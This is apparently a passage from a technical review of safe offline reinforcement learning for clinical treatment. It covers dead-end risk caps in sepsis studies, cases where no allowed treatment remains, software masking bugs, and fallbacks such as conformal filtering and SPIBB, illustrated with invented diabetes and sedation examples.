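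The test used ten simulated sepsis patients. The outcome was the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure in which lower is better, after 96 hours. A guarded policy trained on data from 100 other simulated patients reached 7.06, compared with 9.34 for ordinary deep Q-learning. It kept blood lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, below the safety threshold 89.6% of the time, compared with 78.8%. Ordinary deep Q-learning lacks both the guard and the conservative penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much the guard contributes. A guarded policy trained on the test patient's own simulated data reached a score of 5.82 and kept lactate below the threshold 99.9% of the time, but a clinic would not have such data for a new patient.

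A simulator fitted to patient records still has the problem of overlap, even though it will return an outcome for any dose, including one that no clinician has given. Each record contains the response only to the treatment that the patient received. Wang and colleagues fitted their simulators to such records, supplemented by simplified equations for the physiology. They note that agreement with the records doesn't validate a simulator for other treatments, and that more observational data of the same kind would not fix this.

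## Capping a treatment's probability by its estimated risk

Safety bans and support cutoffs make each treatment either available or unavailable. A cap on a treatment's probability can instead be set lower for more dangerous treatments. This requires an estimate of how dangerous each treatment is in each state. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) derives this estimate from patient records by training a value function that reflects only whether the patient dies. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the cap for agents that learn by exploring, for example in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

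### Dead-ends and the chance of death

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. Death may come many steps later, and every state on the way there is also a dead-end. In a rescue state, by contrast, some choice of treatments is certain to lead to recovery, though the patient can still die if doctors choose badly.

To measure the danger, Fatemi and colleagues give a reward of −1 at the step on which the patient dies and 0 at every other step, including recovery. They set the discount factor to 1, so a patient's total reward is −1 for death and 0 for recovery, and the expected total is minus the probability of death. With discounting, the expected total would no longer equal this, because later deaths would count for less.

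The optimal Q-function for this reward, Q_D*, assumes that every later treatment is the one that gives the lowest chance of death. So −Q_D*(s, a) is the minimum probability of death for a patient in state s who gets treatment a now, and the real risk is higher if later treatments are less than ideal.

This probability has three parts:

$$-Q_D^{*}(s,a)=F_D(s,a)+P_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a)$$

F_D is the chance that the patient dies at the next step, and P_D is the chance that the next state is a dead-end. M_D is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best treatment. Suppose a treatment kills 5% of patients immediately and puts 15% into a dead-end, and that 10% of the remaining 80% die later despite the best treatment. Then M_D is 0.08, and −Q_D* is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.28.

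### The security condition

Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it limits each treatment according to the chance that the treatment leads to death or a dead-end at the next step. For every level λ between 0 and 1,

$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(a|s)\le 1-\lambda$$

A treatment with at least an 80% chance of such an outcome may be given at most 20% of the time. Nobody can check this directly, because it requires knowing which states are dead-ends. They therefore use a cap based on the value function:

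$$\pi(a|s)\le 1+Q_D^{*}(s,a)$$

This cap is sufficient to meet the security condition. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then −Q_D* is also at least λ, because M_D is a probability and can't be negative. The cap, 1 + Q_D*, is therefore at most 1 − λ, so a policy that stays under it gives the treatment at most 1 − λ of the time. In the example above, the security condition allows the treatment up to 80% of the time, while the cap allows only 72%, because it also accounts for the deaths in M_D.

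The proof uses the exact Q_D*, but in practice Q_D* has to be estimated. Fatemi and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the estimate equals −1 in every dead-end, is never positive, and is never higher than the result of applying one Bellman update to it. Clipping the values ensures that none is positive. The Bellman requirement is harder to meet, and they concede that overestimated values violate it. Q-learning on fixed records tends to overestimate values, which here makes treatments look safer than they are.

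If the values in dead-ends reach only −0.7 instead of −1, the guarantee weakens. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end could then be given up to 44% of the time, instead of 20%.

### Why a capped policy can be more dangerous

The theorem ensures that very dangerous treatments are rare, but not that a capped policy is safer than an uncapped one. The calculations in this subsection are not from the paper and assume that the risk estimates are exact.

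A deterministic policy gives its chosen treatment with probability 1. It complies with the cap only if 1 + Q_D* is 1, meaning the treatment carries no risk of death. If every option carries some risk, as is normal in intensive care, the cap rules out every deterministic policy, including the one that always picks the safest treatment.

Suppose there are two treatments, with death risks of 0.2 and 0.6. The caps are 0.8 and 0.4.

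| Policy | Probability of the safer treatment | Probability of the riskier treatment | Risk of death | Within the caps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safer one | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| Safest policy within the caps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Riskiest policy within the caps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Always the riskier one | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | No |

The cap stops a policy from always giving the riskier treatment, but it also forces any compliant policy to give that treatment to at least 20 of every 100 patients. This causes 8 more deaths per 100 patients than always giving the safer treatment.

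With two treatments, if the safer one has risk p and the other has risk q, the cap adds at least p(q − p) to the risk, provided that p + q is at most 1. (If p + q is more than 1, the caps add up to less than 1 and no policy can comply. The next section covers this problem.) For risks of 0.01 and 0.05, the addition is only 4 deaths in 10,000. The cap adds more risk for sicker patients, and it can add even more when there are many treatments. If one treatment has a risk of 0.48 and 24 others have a risk of 0.98 each, the only compliant policy has a risk of 0.72.

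Mixing treatments, as the cap does, hedges against errors in the risk estimates by making the result less extreme, but it never gives the lowest average risk here. Suppose the two estimates are the wrong way round with probability w. Always giving the supposedly safer treatment then has an average risk of 0.20 + 0.40w, compared with 0.28 + 0.24w for the 80:20 policy. The 80:20 policy has the lower risk only if w is above one half, and in that case always giving the other treatment has a lower risk still.

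The cap makes more sense for exploration, which it was designed for, because an agent that has to try actions with unknown effects should try the apparently dangerous ones less often. A policy trained on fixed records and then used in a clinic isn't meant to experiment on patients. A limit on the average risk of death, one of the expected-cost limits discussed later, would allow the policy that always gives the safer treatment.

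Fatemi and colleagues use the values to warn clinicians about treatments and patients, and they don't deploy a capped policy either. They caution against relying on the method alone or using it to replace a clinician. A doctor who sees a warning on the riskier treatment can choose not to give it. The counterexample is therefore an objection to imposing the cap on an automatic policy, and the warnings have to be judged by how well they identify danger.

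### Warnings in the sepsis study

The study used intensive-care records of 19,611 people with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The study divided them into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and one of 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. A recurrent neural network summarized each patient's history as a state.

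Fatemi and colleagues trained two value networks on these states. One estimates Q_D, and the other estimates Q_R, using a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, as a check on the first. A treatment gets a red flag only if Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. A yellow flag uses looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, they apply the same thresholds to the median values across the 25 treatments, because the maximum would be too sensitive to extreme errors.

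The criteria for these flags are much looser than the mathematical definition of a dead-end, in which every treatment has a Q_D of −1. A red flag requires a median estimated death risk of only 25%, so up to 12 of the 25 treatments may have a lower estimated risk. Fatemi and colleagues warn against interpreting even red flags as exact dead-ends.

The networks were tested on 2,942 patients held out of training. The table gives the share of cases with a red flag at various times before the end of the record.

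| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged: died | Treatments flagged: survived | States flagged: died | States flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

False alarms are rare. If all 282 test patients who died and all 2,660 who survived had records reaching back 24 hours, about 34 treatments would be flagged at that point among those who died and about 16 among the survivors, so about two-thirds of the flags would belong to patients who died.

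The table doesn't show that the 12% of treatments flagged are detrimental, although Fatemi and colleagues describe them that way. Every treatment has a low value for a patient close to death, and at 24 hours the share of states flagged, 10.6%, is nearly as high as the share of treatments flagged. Most of the treatment flags may therefore identify very ill patients rather than poor decisions.

They do offer further evidence that treatment matters. They took 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors who had enough data before and after their first flag, red or yellow, and aligned the records at that flag. The two groups had similar values and SOFA scores before the flag but diverged afterwards. Values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, at about the same time as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply, and the networks gave higher values to other treatments than to those the patients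 received. But doctors raise doses when they see a patient getting worse, often on evidence that isn't recorded in the database, so higher doses could be a response to the decline rather than a cause of it. They leave this question to future work.

About half of the patients in that comparison survived, so a first flag of either colour is clearly no proof of a dead-end.

Past records also can't establish that a patient had no chance, because a dead-end is a state in which every possible treatment fails, including those that no clinician tried on similar patients. The study's definition of death makes this worse because it includes patients whose families or doctors ended life support. One patient described in the appendix died soon after the family asked for comfort care only. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, those patients will die and the network will learn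 that the condition is hopeless. A hospital that then used the network's flags to decide when to stop treatment would produce more such records. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method alone to exclude patients from treatment.

The estimated risks aren't reliable as probabilities either. Deaths are a small share of the recorded steps, so every training batch of 64 steps included two extra steps that ended in death. Given stays of 12 to 72 hours, such steps appeared in training between two and seven times as often as they occur. This pushes the estimated risk up, while overestimation of the Q-values pushes it down, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A warning requires only a useful ranking of patients, and its threshold can be adjusted on other data, but the cap 1 + Q_D uses the estimate itself, so these errors change how often patients would get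 each treatment.

The authors acknowledge other limits to the study. They didn't test the networks at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments that the networks advised against. They trained the networks with DDQN, the standard method that performed badly on the Singapore diabetes records, rather than a method designed for fixed data. Using the median reduces the effect of extrapolation, but they think some of that effect probably remains.

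### A version that looks at the worst outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replaced the DDQN networks with networks that estimate the whole distribution of the return instead of its average, and added the training penalty from conservative Q-learning. They then calculated the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 0.1, for example, the program draws 1,000 values from the estimated distribution and averages the lowest 100.

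CVaR is never higher than the ordinary average, so the cap 1 + CVaR is at least as strict as 1 + Q_D, and the proof of the security condition still works. But a stricter cap doesn't mean a safer policy. The exact return can only be −1 or 0, so for a treatment with a death risk of p,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\min(1,\;p/\alpha)$$

For the two treatments with risks of 0.2 and 0.6, setting α to 0.8 lowers the caps to 0.75 and 0.25. The only compliant policy then has a risk of 0.30, compared with 0.28 under the original cap and 0.20 for always giving the safer treatment. At any lower α, no policy complies. (These figures are again not from the paper.)

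Killian and colleagues also use the values as warnings and leave the treatment to clinicians. The same formula helps explain why their warnings come earlier. With exact distributions, a CVaR threshold of −0.5 flags every treatment whose death risk is at least α/2, or 5% when α is 0.1. Lowering α would then be another way to make the warnings more sensitive, but it couldn't improve the ranking of patients. Learned distributions are approximate, so the effect in practice could differ.

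They tested the method on 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died, using hourly steps. The records came from MIMIC-IV, which covers later years at the same Boston hospital and overlaps with MIMIC-III from 2008 to 2012, so this was not an external validation. On average, the new method raised warnings 10 hours earlier than the original.

The next table shows how many test patients got a warning at any point in their stay. At α = 1, CVaR equals the average. The last column follows from the 167 deaths and 1,070 survivors in the test set.

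| Method | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New method, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New method, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New method, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

At an α of 0.1, the method misses few deaths but also flags most survivors. A flag gives a doctor very little information, since 17% of flagged patients died, compared with 13.5% of all test patients. Killian and colleagues present this trade-off as a choice for the clinician, who can set α and the thresholds to suit the task.

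The new method seems to rank patients better than the original, regardless of the threshold. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.791, compared with 0.663 for the original. The AUC is roughly the chance that a patient who died gets a worse score than one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. Adding only the conservative penalty to the original method raised the AUC to 0.769, and estimating the distribution without the penalty raised it to 0.774, so either change alone brings most of the gain. This suggests that much of the weakness of the 2021 networks came from how they were trained. But the penalty has to be mild, because the new method did worse than the original at strengths above 0.2 (the tuned value was 0.035).

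Part of the improvement may come from tuning. Killian and colleagues ran 100 trials to choose the settings for their own networks but describe no such search for the original method. The new method's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.71 when they trained on 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, and reached 0.79 only with the full data, on which they had chosen the settings. It still outperformed the original method at every data size.

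### Switching policies and limiting a measurement

Estimated danger can also trigger a change of policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), which isn't about medicine, an agent pursues its task until the estimated danger passes a threshold, and a separate recovery policy then corrects its behaviour. This avoids the counterexample above, because the agent can stop taking a dangerous action altogether. The proof that the agent never enters a dead-end applies to states in which a safe action exists at every step (so the lowest achievable danger is exactly zero), but few patients in intensive care are in such a state.

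A more recent sepsis study, *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), bases its safety limit on blood lactate instead of an estimated chance of death. Its policy sets oxygen, vasopressors and fluids on continuous scales. Clinicians can check whether a patient is over the limit by measuring lactate, but they can't measure Q_D. The study uses lactate because patients with higher levels die more often, but that association alone doesn't show that a treatment that lowers lactate will save lives.

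## How a policy ends up with no allowed treatment to choose

If the only two treatments for a patient have death risks of 0.6 and 0.7, the caps from the previous section are 0.4 and 0.3. No policy can comply with both, because the caps add up to only 0.7 and the probabilities of the two treatments must add up to 1. This is one of four ways a system can run out of permitted treatments. They are easy to confuse because a program may show the same error, or the same plausible recommendation, in all of them.

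| Situation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules conflict | The allowed set is empty | One rule requires metformin and another bars it |
| The policy avoids every allowed treatment | The allowed set is not empty, but Z = 0 | The policy always gives one treatment, and a rule bars it |
| The data support no allowed treatment | The allowed set is not empty, but none of it has support | Clinicians never gave the allowed drugs to similar patients |
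| The caps are too low | The caps add up to less than 1 | 25 treatments, each capped at 0.03, give 0.75 |

Z can be zero even when the data are good. Suppose a policy always gives the clinicians' most common treatment, which for the invented patient is no change, and the only rule in force is the one requiring intensification. Z is then 0, although 50 similar patients received metformin and 24 received an SGLT2 inhibitor. A different policy trained on the same records would have an allowed treatment to choose, but no policy would if the allowed set were empty, however much data it learned from.

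### Which rules can empty the allowed set

The Singapore diabetes rules can't leave a patient with no allowed treatment. Each of the four rules that Nambiar and colleagues used bars starting one group of drugs, so together they remove at most four of the 13 options. A patient over 70 with past pancreatitis and an eGFR below 30 still has nine. The doctor can keep, raise or lower the current doses, or start acarbose, a DPP-4 inhibitor, a thiazolidinedione or one of three kinds of insulin. In general, a set of rules can't ban every treatment if there is at least one option that none of them ever bans.

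But these rules achieve this by ignoring the drugs a patient already takes. If someone on metformin has an eGFR of 25, the policy can keep or raise the dose without breaking a rule. An earlier system built on the same Singapore registry, described in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bee and colleagues, 2021), used rules to select candidate drugs and a Q-function to rank them. Its stricter rules forbid raising metformin below an eGFR of 45 and call for stopping it below 30.

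Applying that stopping rule to the later study's 13 options would leave this patient with no allowed treatment, but only because the list has no option to stop a drug. The patient stays on metformin if the doses are maintained or raised, or if another drug is added. Lowering the doses also keeps the patient on metformin, unless a dose can be lowered to zero.

A requirement is riskier than a ban on one drug because it removes every option except the required one. Many of the studies reviewed in *Potentially inappropriate prescribing for adults living with diabetes mellitus* count leaving out metformin as a prescribing error. The review itself recommends metformin first "unless contraindicated". If a programmer encodes the requirement without that exception, the invented patient has no allowed treatment, because the requirement permits only metformin and the kidney rule bars it.

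Limits on a dose can also conflict with limits on how fast it changes. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a sedation system that allows at most 100 micrograms of propofol per kilogram per minute and a change of at most 20 per five-minute interval. If a patient is already receiving 130 when the system takes over, the next dose must be at most 100 and at least 110, so no dose is allowed. A program that applies the two limits one after the other won't report this conflict. For a proposed dose of 90, it returns 110 if it applies the limit on changes last, which breaks the dose limit, and 100 if it applies the dose limit last, which breaks the limit on changes.

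Rules about predicted outcomes can bar every treatment for a very sick patient, because each one may lead to a forbidden result. Krasowski and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee by assuming that the system starts in a state with at least one verified safe action. They count an action as verified only if every state it can lead to also has a verified safe action, except at the end of the episode. Hospitals can't ensure such a start, because they don't choose the condition in which patients arrive. The verification may also reject safe actions, so finding no verified action doesn't prove that no safe one exists.

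### When the caps leave no policy

If the cap on the probability of choosing each of K treatments is 1 minus the treatment's estimated death risk, the caps add up to K minus the sum of the risks. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a policy can comply only if the caps add up to at least 1. This requires an average risk of at most 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two treatments and 96% for 25. At a dead-end, every risk is 1, so every cap is 0 and no policy can comply.

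The outcome therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the options. Suppose the two treatments with risks of 0.6 and 0.7 each come in two doses that carry the same risk. Listing the doses separately gives caps of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These add up to 1.4, so a compliant policy now exists, although the patient is in the same danger. One can't infer much about the patient from a failure of this kind without also knowing the number of options.

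Banning a treatment makes this more likely, because the probabilities of the remaining treatments must still add up to 1 without exceeding their caps. If only one treatment remains, the policy must give it with probability 1, which the cap permits only if the estimated risk is zero.

Errors in the estimates can also hide a dead-end. If the network assigns a death risk of 0.7 to each of 25 treatments when the true risk is 1, the caps are 0.3 each and add up to 7.5, so the program continues normally.

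### Solving case two

In case two, the only allowed treatment is basal insulin (E), and the learned policy gives it a probability of 0. Rescaling therefore gives

$$\pi_{\mathcal{A}}(E|s)=\frac{\pi(E|s)}{Z(s)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. The masked Q-function does return an answer:

$$\arg\max_{a\in\{E\}}Q(s,a)=E,\qquad Q(s,E)=0.60$$

This makes the Q-function look more dependable, but the masked policy would have chosen insulin at any Q-value, even −50, because insulin was the only allowed treatment. A cautious training method can't change that. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses conservative Q-learning for insulin. In case two, that method's penalty on rare treatments could greatly lower insulin's Q-value, and the masked policy would still choose insulin.

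The stochastic policy gives basal insulin, the only allowed treatment, a probability of zero because the records contain no example of it. The division then fails, which alerts the designer to the missing evidence. The Q-function is no safer here, because it outputs "add basal insulin, 0.60" without any warning, and a doctor can't tell that value from one based on 50 patients.

The same conflict would appear with a Q-function if a support filter were applied. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* applies one through batch-constrained Q-learning. For the invented patient, a support filter with a low cutoff would keep treatments A to D, while the safety rules keep only E. Each leaves at least one treatment, but no treatment passes both, so a program must check for an empty set after applying all the filters.

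Some stochastic policies also lack the warning. The softmax over Q-values with a temperature of 0.1 assigns insulin a probability of 0.16 before masking, based on the same unsupported Q-value. After masking, the probability rises to 1.

### When the allowed mass is tiny but not zero

Suppose the learned policy gives insulin a probability of one in a million instead of zero. Z is then 0.000001, and rescaling gives 0.000001/0.000001, or 1. The policy now recommends insulin with certainty, even though the records are the same. In this respect a tiny Z is worse than a Z of zero, because the division works and no error reveals the problem.

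A designer can avoid this by withholding the recommendation when Z is below a threshold. The designer can base the threshold on how much retraining would change the policy's output. If retraining moves a probability of δ from one allowed treatment to another, their probabilities after masking each change by δ/Z. The two hypothetical training runs in the section on stochastic policies differed by 0.02. With that difference, Z would have to be at least 0.2 to keep the change after masking to 0.10 or less. If the runs differed by 0.001, a Z of 0.01 would be enough. Designers can estimate δ by training with several random seeds.

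This calculation doesn't help when only one treatment is allowed, because that treatment's masked probability is 1 for any positive Z. The designer then has to base the minimum for Z on something else, such as how often the unmasked policy may pick a barred treatment before a person has to review the case. With a minimum of 0.05, a person reviews the case if the unmasked policy would pick a barred treatment more than 95% of the time.

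The example of the invented patient shows that no threshold on Z can replace checking the data. The last column gives the effective sample size for this one decision, calculated as in the opening section.

| Case and policy | Z | Output after masking | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one, learned policy | 0.04 | A 75%, D 25% | 66 |
| Case two, learned policy | 0 | none | none |
| Case two, insulin at one in a million | 0.000001 | E 100% | none |
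| Case two, softmax over Q-values (τ = 0.1) | 0.16 | E 100% | none |

A threshold of 0.05 on Z would withhold the recommendation in case one, the only row with any relevant records, and accept the softmax policy's recommendation of insulin. Z measures how far the policy and the rules disagree. They disagree strongly in case one, but the effective sample size falls only from 79 to 66. This is because the masked policy mostly recommends no change, which 120 patients received, though the DPP-4 inhibitor still has only six records. A system should therefore check both Z and the number of similar patients who received the recommended treatment.

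The sedation system described above uses a related rule. It calculates a confidence score from the width of its forecasts, the number of recent measurements and the disagreement among several Q-functions. If the score is below 2.5 out of 5, the system gives no dose and tells the clinician which data are missing, for example that no result for an inflammation marker has arrived in the past 12 hours. A threshold on Z has no natural value either. To choose one, designers could count how many past visits each candidate threshold would send for review and have clinicians judge a sample of those visits.

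### How software can hide the failure

When these failures occur, programs often still output an ordinary-looking recommendation. The next table shows the result of several common ways to write a mask, assuming exact arithmetic. NaN ("not a number") marks an undefined result.

| Method | If the allowed set is empty | In case two |
|---|---|---|
| Replace barred logits with −100,000,000 | All five treatments at 20% | The four barred treatments at 25% each |
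| Add −100,000,000 to barred logits | The original policy | The original policy |
| Replace barred logits with minus infinity | NaN | NaN |
| Set barred probabilities to 0, divide by Z | NaN | NaN |
| The same, with a tiny constant added to Z | All probabilities 0 | All probabilities 0 |
| Replace barred Q-values with minus infinity, take the maximum | Usually the first option | Insulin |

The first row follows from the softmax formula and the large negative number that Huang and Ontañón describe. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and equal logits give equal probabilities. In case two, insulin's logit is minus infinity because its probability is exactly 0. The four barred treatments each have a higher logit, −100,000,000, so they share all the probability equally.

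Adding the same number M to every logit leaves the differences unchanged, and the mask has no effect at all:

$$\frac{e^{l(a)+M}}{\sum_b e^{l(b)+M}}=\frac{e^{l(a)}}{\sum_b e^{l(b)}}$$

The program would then give metformin 60% of the time to a patient whose kidneys are too weak for it. Rounding can change this result, depending on M and the number format. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding an M of that size therefore rounds away logits between −4 and 4, and the barred treatments become equally likely. With M at −10,000, the program follows the original policy almost exactly.

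If a masked Q-function has an empty allowed set, every value is minus infinity and all the options tie. PyTorch's *torch.argmax* returns the position of the first maximum, according to its documentation, and NumPy does the same. But according to MindSpore's documentation, its result on Ascend chips may not be the first. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6 reported getting the last position when all values were equal, and someone replied that they recalled version 1.7 fixing this.

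The order of the options then decides the treatment. In the diabetes drug list that Sun and colleagues used, the first option is "no prescription change", so choosing it by mistake would attract no attention. Their blood pressure list starts with "no drugs" and ends with a combination of all four drug classes. Without a check for an empty set of allowed treatments, a program using this list could recommend stopping every blood pressure drug on one version of a library and giving all four classes on another.

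An empty set of allowed treatments can also corrupt training if the designer applies the mask in the Bellman update. When the next state has no allowed treatment, the maximum in the Bellman equation becomes the masking number. With a masking number of −100,000,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous treatment is about −99,000,000. The network then learns an extremely low value for that treatment, and the error spreads to earlier visits.

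The probabilities in the first two rows of the table add up to 1, so checking their sum doesn't catch the problem. A more useful check is to compare the final chosen treatment with the allowed set and stop the program if it isn't there. That catches every barred recommendation above, but not an allowed treatment without evidence, which needs the separate check on records.

Before the program is used with patients, developers can test for these failures by giving it an empty allowed set and then a set that contains only a treatment with zero probability. Both tests should produce an explicit error. Developers should repeat them on the clinic's hardware and after every library update. If the set of rules is small, they can also test every combination of patient conditions. The Singapore rules depend on three ranges of eGFR, whether the patient has had pancreatitis and whether the patient is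 over 70, so there are only 12 combinations to test.

The running system's log should record which rule removed each treatment, the value of Z before masking, the number of similar patients who received the chosen treatment, the total of any caps, and the software version. A reviewer can then tell which of the four situations occurred. This matters because a fallback that works when rules contradict each other may be wrong when data are lacking.

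## Fallbacks when the policy offers no allowed treatment

A fallback is what the system does when its normal procedure yields no allowed treatment. The table compares six fallbacks on the invented patient in two cases. In case one, the system has withheld the policy's recommendation because the allowed mass is below a threshold. In case two, the rules allow only basal insulin, which the policy never gives. The fixed protocol, also invented, tries a DPP-4 inhibitor first and insulin second.

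| Fallback | Case one | Case two | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed treatment with the highest Q-value | Insulin | Insulin | Q-values are accurate for treatments the policy avoids |
| Behaviour policy restricted to the allowed set | No change 95%, DPP-4 inhibitor 5% | None | Clinicians have used the allowed treatments on similar patients |
| Holding the current treatment | No change | No change, which a rule bars | The patient can safely wait |
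| Fixed protocol | DPP-4 inhibitor | Insulin | The protocol suits this patient |
| Relaxing rules in order of priority | Not needed | Depends on the order | Clinicians can rank the rules in advance |
| Handing the decision to a clinician | Her choice | Her choice | Someone is available in time |

Two kinds of failure have fairly simple remedies. If the probability caps on risky treatments add up to less than 1, the system can drop the caps and give the treatment with the lowest estimated risk. If the policy avoids an allowed treatment that has plenty of records, the system can use the Q-function to choose among such treatments. Conflicting rules and missing data are harder to deal with.

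### Using the highest Q-value

A system that already has a Q-function can use this fallback with no extra work. But the fallback may return a treatment that has no records, as in case two. It is reasonable only when restricted to treatments with enough records, and patients with no such treatment need a further fallback.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) shows how that further fallback can go wrong. The study combined deep Q-learning with conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. It used records of 29,270 intensive-care patients and 343 combinations of tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen concentration.

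One network estimates Q-values, and another estimates the probability P(a|s) that clinicians would choose each combination. On a separate group of 2,927 patients, Eghbali and colleagues calculated 1 − P for every choice that clinicians actually made. They then found the threshold τ that a share 1 − α of these scores did not exceed. For a new patient, the "confident" set C(s) contains every combination with P(a|s) of at least 1 − τ. The system chooses as follows:

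$$a=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a\in C(s)}Q(s,a) & \text{if } C(s)\neq\varnothing\\ \arg\max_{a}Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When no combination passes the filter, the system chooses from all 343. Suppose the threshold, 1 − τ, is 0.05. If the most likely combination has a probability of 0.06, the system can choose only combinations above 0.05. If the most likely combination has a probability of 0.04, the system can choose any combination, including one that clinicians would almost never use. Low probabilities for every combination are a sign that the patient is unusual or that clinicians disagree about the treatment, so the filter stops applying to some of the patients it was meant to protect.

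Eghbali and colleagues don't report how often the conformal set is empty, but the conformal guarantee gives an upper limit. At their best setting, α = 0.15, the set should contain the clinician's choice at least 85% of the time. It should therefore be empty in at most about 15% of decisions, or some 7,300 of the 48,715 four-hour periods in the test data. This limit is an average over all patients, and the share could be much higher among unusual ones. The 85% is also approximate, because periods from the same patient resemble each other.

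Fitted Q-evaluation estimated 90-day survival at 83.9% under this policy, 81.7% under conservative Q-learning and 74.9% under the physicians. These estimates come only from past records and don't separate out the patients for whom the filter was off. It would be easy to withhold the recommendation when the set is empty. A designer with safety rules would also have to remove barred treatments from the set.

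### Copying clinicians where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a baseline, the existing policy that produced the data, and changes it only where there are enough records. Elsewhere, it relies on clinicians instead of on uncertain Q-values.

Let N(s, a) be the number of times treatment a appears in state s, and N_∧ a threshold. A treatment with fewer than N_∧ records keeps the probability that clinicians gave it. The system adds up the clinicians' probabilities for all the other treatments and gives the total to whichever of them has the highest Q-value:

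$$\pi(a|s)=\begin{cases}\pi_\beta(a|s) & \text{if } N(s,a)<N_\wedge\\ \sum_{b:\,N(s,b)\ge N_\wedge}\pi_\beta(b|s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best treatment with } N(s,a)\ge N_\wedge\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training uses the same split. The Bellman target averages the values of the rarely seen treatments, weighted by the clinicians' probabilities of choosing them, and takes the maximum value among the rest.

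With a threshold of 10, the DPP-4 inhibitor (D, six records) keeps its probability of 0.03 and insulin (E) keeps its probability of 0. The remaining 0.97 goes to metformin, the best of the other three treatments.

| | A: no change | B: metformin | C: SGLT2 inhibitor | D: DPP-4 inhibitor | E: insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
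| Clinicians, allowed set only | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 |
| SPIBB from that baseline, threshold 10 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 |
| SPIBB from that baseline, threshold 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that gives metformin with probability 0.97 breaks the kidney rule almost every time, even though 50 similar patients received the drug and SPIBB worked as intended. Restricting the baseline to the allowed treatments before applying SPIBB solves this. The clinicians' probabilities of 0.60 and 0.03 then become 0.952 and 0.048, and SPIBB can't improve on them because "no change" is the only allowed treatment with at least ten records. If the threshold were 5, the DPP-4 inhibitor's six records would be enough, and it would get all the probability. The choice between no change and adding a drug therefore depends on the threshold the designer sets.

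SPIBB leaves a rare treatment at the clinicians' probability, rather than setting it to zero, because its proof is meant to ensure that the new policy does about as well as the baseline. The value of a rare treatment is unknown, so raising or lowering its probability changes the outcome by an unknown amount. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare treatment but not raise it. For the invented patient without safety rules, this would cut D to 0 and raise B to 1. The proof does not cover the variant, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually performed better. They repeated each experiment 100,000 times on small simulated problems, training a policy on a newly generated dataset each time, and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average.

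The proof says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S|K\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-(\text{estimated gain over the baseline})$$

Here |S| is the number of states, K the number of treatments, and V_max the largest possible size of the return. With 100 states, five treatments, returns between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 10 records, the first term is about 159, although the returns of two policies can differ by at most 2. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 25 million records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also uses a threshold of 10, because it seemed the best compromise in experiments. At thresholds like this, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, so the evidence for SPIBB is its results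 in simulation.

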